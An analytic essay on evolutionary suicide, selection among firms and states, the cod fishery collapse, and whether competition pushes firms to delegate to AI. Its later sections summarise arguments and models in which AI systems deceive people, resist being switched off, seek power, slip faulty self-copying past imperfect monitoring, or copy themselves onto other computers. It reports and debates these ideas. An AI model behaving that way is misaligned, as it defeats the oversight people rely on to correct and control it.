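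Spatial structure can keep relatives together even if they can't recognise one another. *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* (Abs, Leman and Ferrière, 2020) models soil microbes that release enzymes to digest dead organic matter. Neighbours can absorb the digested food, as with the bacteria that grew on gelatin. Each cell uses some of its food to make enzymes and the rest to grow. At any one site, a cell that uses 40 per cent for enzymes grows 20 per cent faster than one that uses 50 per cent, so selection always favours using less. Of ten simulated populations that started at 50 per cent, most evolved down to the minimum they needed and died out. Without mutation, populations generally persisted.

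Abs and colleagues then joined 100 such sites into a grid. New cells could move only into neighbouring sites that were empty or that a small disturbance had just cleared, so different strains did not share a site. A strain that made more enzyme had more food at its own site, so it grew better and was more likely to colonise empty sites. When digested food spread slowly between sites, the share of resources devoted to enzyme settled at about 20 per cent. When food spread a hundred times faster, much of it leaked to neighbouring sites and the share settled at about 2 per cent. At still higher rates, selection pushed the share towards zero.

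The grid protects the microbes only while strains stay apart. If dispersal mixes them within sites, strains that make slightly less enzyme can always invade, and the microbes evolve to extinction again.

Harm to the carrier can also stop a trait from increasing, as it did for the consumers whose death rate accelerated with harvesting. Parvinen and Dieckmann suggest that harm from faster growth might do the same in their version of the Ricker model, in which the population dies out when its growth rate passes 19.63. If each extra unit of growth rate, s, also kills 5 per cent of the offspring, the effective growth rate is s × 0.95^s. Selection raises this to its maximum of about 7.2, where the population is safe. If each unit kills only 1 per cent, the maximum is about 37, and the population dies out before reaching it.

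Individuals harmed by a trait may evolve defences against it. In some species, males harass females to get matings, which can reduce the number of young so much that the population evolves to extinction. But females that resist more effectively have more young, so resistance may also spread and reduce what males gain from harassment. Parvinen and Dieckmann cite a 2011 model by Rankin and colleagues in which this joint evolution of harassment and resistance can prevent evolutionary suicide. This can happen within a single population because harassment harms some females more than others, so selection can favour resistance.

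Hin and de Roos (2019) found that cannibalism can save a population from evolutionary suicide. Their paper, *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*, models a predator that changes its diet as it grows, as many fish do. Its young eat the same food as the species that the adults hunt. A body better suited to hunting makes the young worse at feeding, and vice versa.

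In one version of the model, adult predators eat only prey. They keep the prey scarce, which leaves plenty of food for their young but makes the adults compete hard for prey. Selection therefore favours better hunters, and the young become worse at feeding until the predator population suddenly collapses. The prey then multiply and eat so much of the food that young predators can't grow, so the predator can't return.

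If the adults also eat their own young, they control the prey less. The prey become more common and food for the young becomes scarcer, so competition is strongest among the young. Selection then favours young that feed well, and evolution stops at a point where the population persists.

The predator's diet determines whether it needs cannibalism to survive. If the adults can also live well enough on the food of the young, the species survives without cannibalism by giving up hunting. In other versions, non-cannibals stop evolving just short of the boundary, where any disturbance could push them over it.

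### Selection among species

Species also differ in how long they last and how many new species they produce. Jablonski calls these differences species sorting when they come from the organisms' own biology. Sorting can work like ordinary selection if species vary in a trait, the trait affects their survival, and descendant species inherit it. In his main example, geographic range, widespread species are more likely to survive, and related species tend to have ranges of similar size.

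Selection within a species can favour self-fertilising plants, while selection among species may work against them. The formula for greedy groups gives a rough idea of the result, with m set to zero because one species does not convert another. As an invented example, suppose that 1 per cent of the species that don't self-fertilise start to do so every million years. Suppose also that self-fertilising species die out more often, so that their number grows more slowly than the number of other species, by 5 percentage points per million years. Self-fertilising species would then level off at a fifth of all species.

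In this calculation, species selection keeps self-fertilisation uncommon by removing the species that have it, while others continue to evolve into the same danger. It doesn't rescue any self-fertilising species. It is also slow, and Jablonski notes that rates of change tend to fall at each higher level, from genes to organisms to species. He argues that sorting among species is generally too slow to build something as complex as a wing, but may determine how many species have wings. Similarly, species selection could lead to a world where most surviving species have some brake on ruinous traits, but it wouldn't give a brake to a species that lacked one.

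## Whether firms and states undergo selection

Tall trees tend to have seedlings that grow tall, but firms and states have no offspring to inherit their practices. For their competition to resemble evolutionary suicide, something else must make the practices of successful competitors more common. Unsuccessful competitors may disappear, successful ones may grow, or others may copy the successful ones. These processes run at very different speeds, and a harm that one of them would eliminate may persist under another.

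### The argument that markets select

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists can explain much of what firms do without assuming that managers know how to maximise profit. Managers can't know this, because every choice has a range of possible outcomes and only one of them will happen. But only firms that make a profit survive, whatever their managers were thinking. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they have picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long, the only travellers still moving are the ones who happened to pick that road.

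A firm needs only to do better than its actual competitors. Alchian compares this to a race, in which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners are loafing. A tree likewise succeeds by being taller than its neighbours. In both cases, the winner's success doesn't show that the competitors as a whole are doing well.

In "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953), Milton Friedman argued that a business that acts as if it were maximising its returns, whether through calculation, habit or luck, will prosper and expand, while others will lose resources. He concluded that economists may treat firms as if they maximised profit. Alchian was more cautious, because a market can select only from what firms have tried. Friedman's argument also requires success to be repeatable, since a firm that chose well by luck last year can have more money this year without having a better way of choosing.

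Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter filled this gap in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They argued that firms run largely on routines, which are established ways of setting prices, hiring people or making products. A routine can outlast the people who carry it out, so it can act like a gene. In their models, firms with better routines earn more and expand, while firms that earn too little look for new routines by experimenting or copying other firms. Harré (2025) notes in *From Firms to Computation* that institutional knowledge passes between organisations as well as down the generations, so a practice can spread without any firm reproducing.

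Survival alone is weak evidence that a firm has good routines. Alchian borrows the mathematician Émile Borel's example of a million pairs of Parisians who toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years, roughly a hundred pairs would still be playing, purely by luck. A company that has lasted a century may also have survived by luck, and nobody can tell without knowing how many companies started out.

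### Penrose's objection

The economist Edith Penrose criticized biological analogies for firms in 1952. Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?* describes two strands in her criticism. She argued that firms develop through human decisions and motives, above all the pursuit of profit, so a theory without them omits the main cause. Her political objection was that the analogy made the growth of large firms look natural, even inevitable, and so drew attention away from ethics and public policy. Her opposition softened late in life, when she told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson that she had revised her opinion.

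Alchian had already answered part of this. He accepted that managers have purposes, but thought that under uncertainty they often pursue them by copying. They can't tell exactly why a rival has succeeded, so they adopt whatever successful firms visibly have in common. Copying also protects them from blame, since failure is easier to excuse when they followed convention than when they experimented. Some copies are inaccurate, and others then copy the few that turn out better than the original. He named imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection.

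Copying can produce the same mathematics as growth. Suppose a share p of firms use a practice that earns a profit of a, while the others earn b, which is less. Each firm now and then compares itself with another firm chosen at random, and if the other earns more, it may switch, with a probability proportional to the difference. The share then changes at the rate

k × p × (1 − p) × (a − b)

where k measures how readily firms switch. Now suppose that no firm ever copies, but each grows at a rate of k times its profit. The market share of firms with the practice changes at exactly the same rate.

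Copying may spread a practice much faster than differences in growth do, however. If k × (a − b) is 0.1 a year, the practice takes about 46 years to go from 1 per cent of firms to half of them. A firm would struggle to outgrow its rivals at a much higher rate for decades, but it might copy a rival within a year. If copying makes k ten times as large, the practice reaches half of all firms in under five years.

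Fast copying also leaves little time for rare harms to show. Suppose each firm using the practice has about a 1 in 50 chance of being ruined by it each year. In the five years the practice takes to reach half of all firms, only about one in ten of the earliest adopters will have failed. Selection by death would eventually act against the practice, but by then most firms would be using it.

Penrose was right that managers, unlike trees, can see that a practice is dangerous and refuse to copy it. But practices could still spread because they succeed, and a manager who refuses to copy one may still lose customers to competitors who adopt it.

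### How strongly markets favour better firms

Economists measure selection among firms by dividing an industry's productivity growth into two parts. Suppose an industry has two firms with equal numbers of workers. One produces 120 units per worker and the other 80, so the average is 100. A year later they produce 124 and 82, and the better firm has 52 per cent of the workers, so the average is 103.84. Improvements inside the firms account for 3.02 of the increase, and the movement of workers to the better firm for the other 0.82. These within-firm and between-firm parts correspond to the two terms of the Price equation, with each firm treated as a group.

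The between-firm part of productivity growth is usually small. In *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) calculated it for manufacturing industries in four countries up to 2007. In the median industry, it made up 10 per cent of productivity growth in France, 9 per cent in the United States, 6 per cent in Britain and −1 per cent in Germany. The negative figure means that workers moved, on balance, towards less productive firms. Selection was no stronger in Britain and the United States than in France, despite the first two countries' reputation for freer markets.

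They also tested directly whether productive firms grow faster. Productivity explained 14 to 19 per cent of the variation in sales growth in the median industry. Nearly all of that came from recent changes in a firm's productivity, and almost none from its initial level. This fits poorly with the evolutionary view, because selection among firms should reward a lasting advantage. *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada* (Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich, 2025) found that the link between labour productivity and the growth of fixed assets even reverses among the most productive firms, so they are not the fastest growing.

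Dosi and colleagues couldn't distinguish firms that closed from firms with missing data, so their figures leave out selection through closure. Other studies suggest that it occurs. *Decomposing Aggregate Productivity* (2022), which covers American manufacturers from 1977 to 2012, also finds that most productivity growth happened within firms. The contribution from reallocation came mainly from the closure of weaker firms. *Productivity slowdown and firm demographics* (Alais and Scott, 2025) finds that the French firms that closed between 2003 and 2022 were among the least productive. But new firms became less productive over the period, and the movement of labour between firms lowered productivity overall.

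Selection by growth may also be weakening. Biondi, Inferrera and colleagues (2025), in *Declining Job Reallocation in Europe*, found that the rate at which jobs move between existing firms fell by an average of 21 per cent across 19 countries over about two decades. In many of those countries, a firm that becomes more productive now takes on fewer extra workers than it once would have. German data suggest that this is because such firms increasingly raise their prices further above their costs and use methods that need less labour.

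Alchian's criterion for survival was profit, and a firm can raise its profit without becoming more efficient. De Monte (2026), in *Productivity, Markups, and Reallocation*, followed French manufacturers from 1994 to 2016. Before 2000, sales shifted towards firms with higher productivity and firms with higher markups (the gap between price and cost). After 2000, reallocation added almost nothing to productivity, while sales kept shifting towards firms with high markups. If that is typical, markets still select among firms, but they favour high markups, which may do little for anyone except the firms' owners.

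All these numbers depend heavily on method. *Decomposing Aggregate Productivity* shows that the relationship between firm size and productivity can even change sign depending on how economists estimate productivity. *Exploring Reallocation's Apparent Weak Contribution to Growth* (Nishida, Petrin and Polanec, 2013) starts from two reviews, covering 25 countries, that both found weak gains from reallocation. As its title suggests, some of that weakness may come from how the gains are measured. Still, many studies find a small between-firm part, so it would be rash to assume that markets quickly replace worse firms with better ones.

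Most change in how firms work therefore seems to happen inside firms that survive. These studies can't show how much of that change is copying, because they count it together with firms' own inventions. But when one practice sweeps through an industry in a few years, copying is the most likely explanation, since closures and differences in growth are usually too slow. In that case, selection acts on practices more than on firms. A practice can spread among firms that neither outgrow nor outlive their rivals, much as a gene drive can spread even though the mosquitoes that carry it have no more offspring than others.

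### States

Kenneth Waltz compared states to firms in a market in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that no authority stands above states to protect them, so those that defend themselves badly will suffer. The others see this and copy the most successful states, so rivals come to resemble one another. His example is the Prussian army's system of staff officers, which the other major continental powers and Japan imitated after Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. Waltz didn't think this required many states to disappear, and he noted that states disappear far less often than firms.

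The political scientist Tanisha Fazal defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. According to *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022), one state died every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, and about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. There were roughly 65 states then, about a third as many as now, so a typical state's risk of dying was about 0.5 per cent a year.

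That death rate is too low to have done much to stop a practice that other states were copying. In the simple model of greedy and restrained groups, restraint survives only if greedy groups die faster than their greed spreads. Suppose all those deaths had fallen on the half of states that shared some ruinous practice. Each of those states would have had about a 1 per cent chance of dying each year, and the practice would still have taken over if each state passed it on more than once a century.

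The states that died weren't mainly those with bad practices, either. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival. The states most at risk were buffers, which lie between two rivals, as Poland did when Austria, Prussia and Russia divided it in the eighteenth century. Buffers are at risk because each rival fears that the other will take them first. A state can't copy another's location, so these deaths do little to spread good practices. About half of the states that died violently after 1816 later came back, which weakens selection further.

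In *How States Die*, Lemke (2025) also counts groups that control territory without foreign recognition, such as Somaliland. He finds that winning conflicts is not associated with longer survival. Gleditsch, who reviewed the book, reports that defeat does raise the risk of state death, but that the findings fit an international society with rules better than a struggle for power.

Violent state death has almost stopped since 1945. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990 but could not keep it. Fazal credits a norm against conquest, along with nuclear weapons and the growth of trade. She also cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who showed that secure borders let weak states neglect their defences. Mobutu Sese Seko could run Zaire for his own profit partly because he didn't need a strong army to keep its neighbours out. If conquest had still been common,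 states ruled that way would have been more likely to die.

States still gain and lose land. *Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* finds that attempts to take part of another state have remained far more common than people tend to think. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was unusual because it aimed at a whole country, and RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) describes the norm against conquest as crumbling. If that norm fails, the destruction of states could again become a real selection pressure. For now, selection among states happens mostly through imitation. Differences in economic growth also shift power between states, but they seldom eliminate the states that fall behind.

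### The Newfoundland cod fishery

Competition among firms has destroyed a shared resource before. For centuries people fished for cod off Newfoundland and Labrador from small boats, mostly with hooks and lines, and the yearly catch stayed below about 300,000 tonnes. In the 1950s factory trawlers arrived from Europe. They could freeze their catch on board and fish far offshore in winter, where the cod gathered before spawning. The yearly catch reached about 810,000 tonnes in 1968, then collapsed to about 139,000 in 1978.

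In 1977 Canada took control of the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, excluded most foreign ships and set quotas meant to limit the catch to a little under a fifth of the fish each year. But government scientists estimated the stock partly from how much the trawlers caught per hour, and that figure stayed high because skippers were getting better at finding the remaining shoals. The fleet was taking about twice the intended share. Inshore fishermen, whose catches were falling, complained through much of the 1980s that something was wrong.

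By 1989 the scientists had seen their error, and their target implied a quota of 125,000 tonnes. The fisheries minister, worried about jobs, set the quota at 235,000. In July 1992 Canada closed the fishery, and some 30,000 people lost their jobs. The number of adult cod had fallen by about 99 per cent since the early 1960s. Some biologists partly blamed unusually cold water, but Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers concluded in 1994 that overfishing was the cause.

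The cod's behaviour made the danger worse. As their numbers fell, they gathered in a smaller area and stayed densely packed, so catching them hardly became more expensive. Boats would have given up sooner if the last fish had been expensive to find. Similarly, some pathogens never run short of contacts, even as the herd they infect shrinks.

It is tempting to blame the collapse entirely on shared ownership, since a boat that leaves a fish in the sea leaves it for another boat. But the Canadian mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that even a sole owner may profit from wiping out a species. Suppose a stock of N fish grows by rN(1 − N/K) a year, where K is the number the sea can support and r is the growth rate when fish are scarce, and suppose each fish brings the same profit however few are left. One more fish left in the sea adds r(1 − 2N/K) fish a year. The owner could instead sell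 it and earn interest at a rate i. The most profitable stock is the one at which the two returns are equal:

N = (K/2) × (1 − i/r)

If the stock can grow by 5 per cent a year and the interest rate is 3 per cent, the owner does best by keeping a fifth of the natural stock. If the interest rate is 5 per cent or more, the owner does best by catching every fish and banking the money. The danger is greatest for slow-breeding animals such as whales. If a fish stock can grow by 30 per cent a year, an owner facing 5 per cent interest would keep about 42 per cent of the natural stock. Cod breed quickly enough that a well-informed owner would probably have preserved them. After 1977 Canada was close to being a sole owner, and it failed mainly because it misjudged the stock and then gave way to pressure over jobs.

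Clark's result also means that a ruined resource is not by itself evidence of ruinous competition. The other conditions have to be checked separately, and the cod fishery meets several. Better gear was profitable at every step because a boat that used it caught more than its neighbours could. Boat owners copied one another's gear, though government aid also helped the fleet to grow. The boats damaged a stock they all depended on, and the quotas did not stop the decline in time.

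The fishery is a weaker example of crossing an extinction boundary. The cod stayed scarce for decades after the closure, which suggests that they had crossed some threshold, but they didn't die out. In 2024 Canada reopened a small commercial fishery with a quota of 18,000 tonnes. The fishing industry also survived, because many boats switched to snow crab and shrimp, which had become more plentiful and by the late 1990s were bringing in more money than cod had. The closest biological parallel is therefore evolutionary collapse rather than evolutionary suicide.

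## Whether competition rewards delegation to AI

Competition will spread delegation to AI, as it spread better gear through the cod fleet, only if firms and states that cut human review do better than rivals that keep it. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made the best-known argument that they will. In 2023 he argued that competition would push companies and armed forces to hand control to AI, and that natural selection would then favour selfish AI systems over obedient ones.

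### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks thinks AI systems meet all three. Companies build many different systems, and customers adapt them to different jobs. Developers reuse designs, data and training methods that worked before, so new systems resemble old ones even if nobody copies them directly. And people adopt some systems far more widely than others.

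He then describes how competition could remove human review. A company gives some work to an AI system because it is cheaper than a person, and at first employees check the results carefully. After months without finding a mistake, the company stops checking to save money. If the system has written successful adverts for a year, managers may stop giving it detailed instructions and just ask for a new campaign. Later they may give it a bank account or the power to hire people. Companies and countries that delegate less lose ground to those that delegate more.

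The last step is about the AI systems themselves. A system ordered never to break the law has fewer options than one ordered not to get caught. A system that is hard to switch off outlasts one that is easy to switch off. Hendrycks expects such advantages to add up over many generations, until the most successful systems deceive people and seek power. He calls these systems selfish as a biologist might call a parasite selfish, without implying intention.

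The argument combines competition among firms and states, which may reward delegation, with competition among AI systems for users and computing power, which may reward selfishness. Either effect could occur without the other. Firms might keep removing human review even if every AI system stayed obedient, and a selfish system might spread among firms that gained nothing from it. If delegation is the trait, the condition that the trait benefits its carrier at every step applies to firms and states, but most of the theoretical debate has been about the AI systems.

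### Machines that make machines

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model competition among AI systems in a market economy. Each firm owns a machine and supplies it with electricity. The machine can produce more machines or goods for people, and the AI that runs it decides the split. The AI first makes a fixed number of copies of the machine, h, and then uses the remaining capacity to make goods. Every copy runs the same AI.

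People get the most goods when each machine makes exactly one copy, just enough to replace itself. Suppose an error in the software leads one machine to make 1.01 copies. Its descendants inherit the error, so their number grows by 1 per cent a generation while the number of normal machines stays the same.

Firms can still cut off the electricity, so whether the error spreads depends on how much they know about each machine. If buyers understand every machine's software perfectly, the price of machines that copy themselves too much can fall to zero. A firm would then be spending money on electricity to make copies that nobody would pay for, so it does better to leave such a machine off. If buyers cannot tell machines apart, all machines sell for the same price and get the same electricity, and the error spreads.

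Ely and Szentes consider a third case the most realistic. Before buying a machine, a firm sees a reading of how many copies the machine's parent made, but the reading is slightly wrong at random. A reading higher than any normal machine could give exposes a faulty one. Even if firms scrap all the copies whenever this happens, the fault spreads if

h × (chance of a normal-looking reading) > 1

As an invented example, suppose the reading can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, and the likelihood of an error falls steadily with its size, reaching zero at 0.1. A normal machine then never reads above 1.1, so any higher reading exposes a fault. A machine that makes 1.01 copies is exposed only 0.5 per cent of the time. Since 1.01 × 0.995 is about 1.005, its line grows. A machine that makes 1.05 copies is exposed 12.5 per cent of the time, and its line shrinks. More accurate readings would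 catch smaller faults, but a small enough fault would always get through. Ely and Szentes conclude that unless monitoring is perfect, the only stable outcome is one in which machines make only machines and people get no goods.

This conclusion depends on how the errors are distributed. Ely and Szentes assume that the likelihood of an error changes smoothly with its size, which makes the largest errors extremely rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine that makes 1.01 copies would expose itself 5 per cent of the time. As long as firms scrapped the copies, its line would shrink by about 4 per cent a generation, and the lines of machines with larger faults would shrink faster. Imperfect monitoring can therefore work if even a small fault carries a high enough risk of exposure.

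A fault that does spread may also do so slowly. With a growth advantage of 0.5 per cent a generation, a line that starts as one machine in a million needs about 2,800 generations to reach half of all machines. In reality, people could use that time to improve the monitoring or correct the software, but the model assumes they can't change the software.

The model doesn't test whether delegation is profitable for a firm. Every firm in it already relies on AI, and in a stable market all of them earn zero profit, so no firm gains an advantage over another by delegating more. But the model does show that an AI system can spread even if the firm that owns it gains nothing.

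### Breeding and wild selection

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, object that domestic animals meet Hendrycks's three conditions just as wild ones do. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more offspring than others. Yet many breeds are gentle and obedient, because people decide which dogs breed and have often killed the aggressive ones. People also decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw, and Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit. Developers also make large, planned changes and borrow ideas from rivals, so selfishness has less chance to build up through many small steps.

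Boudry and Friederich point out that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for killing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with them that selection for usefulness is unlikely to produce AI that wants to dominate people, but expects it to produce AI that tells users what they want to hear, which may strengthen their unrealistic beliefs.

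Market competition can also make a technology safer. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. Boudry and Friederich give the example of Pan Am. The bombing of one of its planes over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious failures in its security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. This was an own-failure cost because it fell on Pan Am rather than its rivals. The example suggests that competition will favour careful use of AI where people can trace a failure to one company and make that company pay.

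Boudry and Friederich give two reasons why AI may be harder to control than aircraft or nuclear reactors. People use AI for so many purposes that regulators can't list all the ways it might go wrong, and its designers don't fully understand how it works. Boudry and Friederich don't think either problem makes selfish AI likely, since people would still choose among systems by their behaviour.

The best reply is that observing a system's behaviour does not reliably reveal rare failures. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that as AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour in tests, because nobody will understand their inner workings. Suppose a system passes 10,000 tests without a dangerous failure. By the usual statistical standard, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 dangerous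 failures a day if people used it a million times daily. Müller and colleagues add that more useful systems tend to be harder to control, so breeders who select for usefulness may also be selecting for danger.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that people will have to judge AI by its outward behaviour, but replies that dog breeders always did the same. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because an AI company that misjudges a system may sell it to millions of customers, while a breeder who misjudges a puppy has only one dangerous dog. This suggests that accidents with AI could do more harm, but it doesn't show that selection will make AI systems steadily more selfish.

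Both sides think that if AI systems escaped from their breeders, copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power, selection would resemble selection in the wild and would be dangerous. Boudry supports a ban on releasing AI agents that can replicate themselves. The two sides disagree about how close this is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, but natural selection also requires the copies to vary and compete. Rana and Singh (2026) complain in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that nobody has defined a measurable point at which AI stops being under its breeders' control.

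Even when people remain in control, they may not be selective enough about which AI systems they support. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a world in which behaviour that benefits people slows an AI system's own reproduction. People can offset this by giving more resources to the systems they favour or restoring them after failures. But if they direct this help too inaccurately, selection favours no alignment, where none of the AI's behaviour serves people. As in Ely and Szentes's model, the result depends on how well people can tell good systems from bad ones.

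A company that controls its AI systems still has to compete with other companies. A dog breeder can decide which puppies to raise and still go out of business by raising dogs that nobody wants. Similarly, an AI company or its customers could have full control over their systems and still remove human review because rivals have done so. Finding out whether this happens requires evidence about firms.

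### Using AI and profiting from it

Using AI, profiting from it and removing human review are separate steps, and most available figures are about use. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in December that, according to Census Bureau data, 25 per cent of American business establishments use AI, and more than 60 per cent do in computing and publishing. Adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier, although growth has slowed among establishments with fewer than ten employees.

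Estimates of how many firms use AI differ widely between surveys. A Federal Reserve (2026) note compares two from late 2025. One found that 18 per cent of firms used AI, while the other put the figure at 78 per cent after giving more weight to firms with more employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a Census survey in which 18 per cent of firms used AI in some part of their business, and weighting by employment raised that to only 32 per cent. Most of the gap must therefore come from other differences between the surveys, such as the questions and the firms that answered them.

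Fewer companies report that AI has affected their operating profit. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37 per cent of the companies surveyed reported any effect, and that share had not grown. As the forest example shows, AI can give a firm an advantage over its rivals without raising its profit. Suppose AI lets every firm in an industry cut its costs by 5 per cent, and competition forces them all to cut their prices by the same amount. None of them would report a higher profit, but a firm that went without AI would lose customers or money. To find out whether AI pays, a researcher has to compare firms that use it with rivals that don't.

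Bonney and colleagues come closer to this comparison. They found that firms which used AI more broadly also performed better. But well-run firms may have more money and skill to adopt AI, so their success could explain their use of AI rather than result from it. Broad use also differs from delegation, since a firm could use AI in every department and still have employees check everything the AI produces.

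*AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026), an article in the trade publication Human Resources Director, reports that a few American industries that rely heavily on AI are shedding workers while their output per worker rises fast. This is consistent with a benefit from delegation, but an industry average can't show whether the firms that delegated most did best. The article also cites Goldman Sachs research suggesting that wider job losses tend not to come until a recession. If weak firms also tend to survive until a recession, any advantage heavy AI users have over their rivals may not show up in closures until the next one.

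### Dropping human review

The number of jobs a company cuts is a poor measure of how much review it has removed. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that companies blamed AI for a record 38,579 planned job cuts in the United States in May 2026, but for only 1,265 in October. A publisher that replaced its writers with AI and kept all its editors would cut more jobs but remove less review than one that kept every writer and let them publish AI text unread.

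Surveys of how firms use AI have a similar problem. Bonney and colleagues report that 66 per cent of firms that use AI use it only to help people with their tasks, and that only 2 per cent have cut jobs because of it. Slides from the National Academies about the survey add that, of the firms that have replaced tasks with AI, 71 per cent have replaced only a small number. These figures suggest that few firms had handed over whole jobs by early 2026. But AI counts as "helping" whether an employee checks every line of its work or approves it without reading it.

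A simple calculation shows when dropping review would pay. Suppose checking a piece of AI work costs c, the AI gets a fraction p of its work wrong, and every mistake that gets through costs the firm L. If the checker would catch every mistake and could correct it at no extra cost, dropping the check pays when

c > p × L

For example, if a check costs $50 and a mistake costs the firm $200, the firm saves money by dropping the check once the AI gets less than a quarter of its work wrong. L includes only the firm's own losses, so a mistake that costs other people a million dollars doesn't affect the calculation unless the firm has to pay.

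The failure rate differs greatly between tasks, even within one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much the company's AI agents speed up its own research. In October, the agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks involving monitoring the training of new models, but failed at 75 per cent of those involving complex code for running finished ones. With the costs in the example, it would be worthwhile to stop checking the monitoring but not the code. Some failures are obvious, such as a program that doesn't run, so fewer mistakes would go unnoticed than these figures suggest.

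As AI improves, firms will profit from dropping review on more and more tasks if the cost of a mistake stays the same. This can happen without firms becoming more reckless. But the cost of a mistake may also rise if firms give AI larger tasks or access to more of their money. Competition will therefore reward firms for removing some checks and punish them for removing others, and the balance will shift as AI systems change.

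Some firms have delegated too much to AI and gone back to hiring people. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again for customers who wanted them. But Klarna did not delegate less overall. By late 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents.

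The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs because an AI system was answering customers' calls. The employees' union said that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime. In August the bank apologised and let the employees keep their jobs. A few weeks later the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government. Deloitte had used AI to help write the report, which cited publications that didn't exist.

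In all three cases, the mistake hurt the company that made it, and its customers, employees or readers noticed quickly. These are the conditions under which the harm a company suffers from its own mistakes should hold delegation back. But a few well-known reversals can't show how often this happens. Firms that dropped review and benefited have no reason to say so, and neither do firms whose mistakes nobody has noticed yet.

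The evidence also reveals little about whether competition causes firms to remove human review, since even a monopoly would save money by dropping an unnecessary check. To show that competition was responsible, a study would have to find that firms remove more review when their rivals do, or when they face more rivals. The surveys show that AI is spreading and that its heaviest users perform better, but the claim that firms have to remove human review to survive remains an assertion.

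### AI laboratories

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both said that their caution may depend on their rivals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the safeguards the company requires before releasing a dangerous model. When OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025, it said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

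In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with a policy that no longer committed it to pause on its own. Anthropic argued in the new policy that if careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

These documents are better evidence of rivalry than anything available for ordinary firms, because the companies themselves cite rivalry as a reason. But OpenAI's clause allows it to lower its safeguards and doesn't show that it has. Anthropic did drop a commitment, but a company that wanted fewer restrictions for other reasons might also blame its competitors. The evidence would be more convincing if a laboratory kept a safeguard until a particular rival abandoned it, then quickly did the same. Safety policies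 also deal mainly with training and releasing models, so they reveal little about how much of its own work a laboratory leaves unchecked.

There is also evidence of restraint. Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Competition therefore does not always force laboratories to release their best models as soon as possible.

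Both companies may have selfish reasons for restraint, since a dangerous model could badly damage the company that released it. A company also loses less by holding back while its main rival does the same. The report therefore shows that competition hasn't removed all caution, but it doesn't show how long that caution would last if one company stopped holding back.

A laboratory that keeps a model in-house can still delegate work to it, even though customers can't. Axios reported that employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic pointed out that this wouldn't make a model safe. OpenAI's researchers already rely heavily on AI agents, and Udinmwen reports that some use up to $23,000 of computing a day to run them. The company evidently believes this is worth the expense, although it also says that people are still central to AI development.

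OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to make safety rules compulsory. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that he did so the same weekend in September that the company described using AI to speed up its research. A company in a harmful competition might well behave like this, continuing to compete while asking everyone to stop together. But the two statements don't prove that OpenAI continues because of rivalry, since it may also expect the research to be valuable whatever its competitors do.

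### Armed forces

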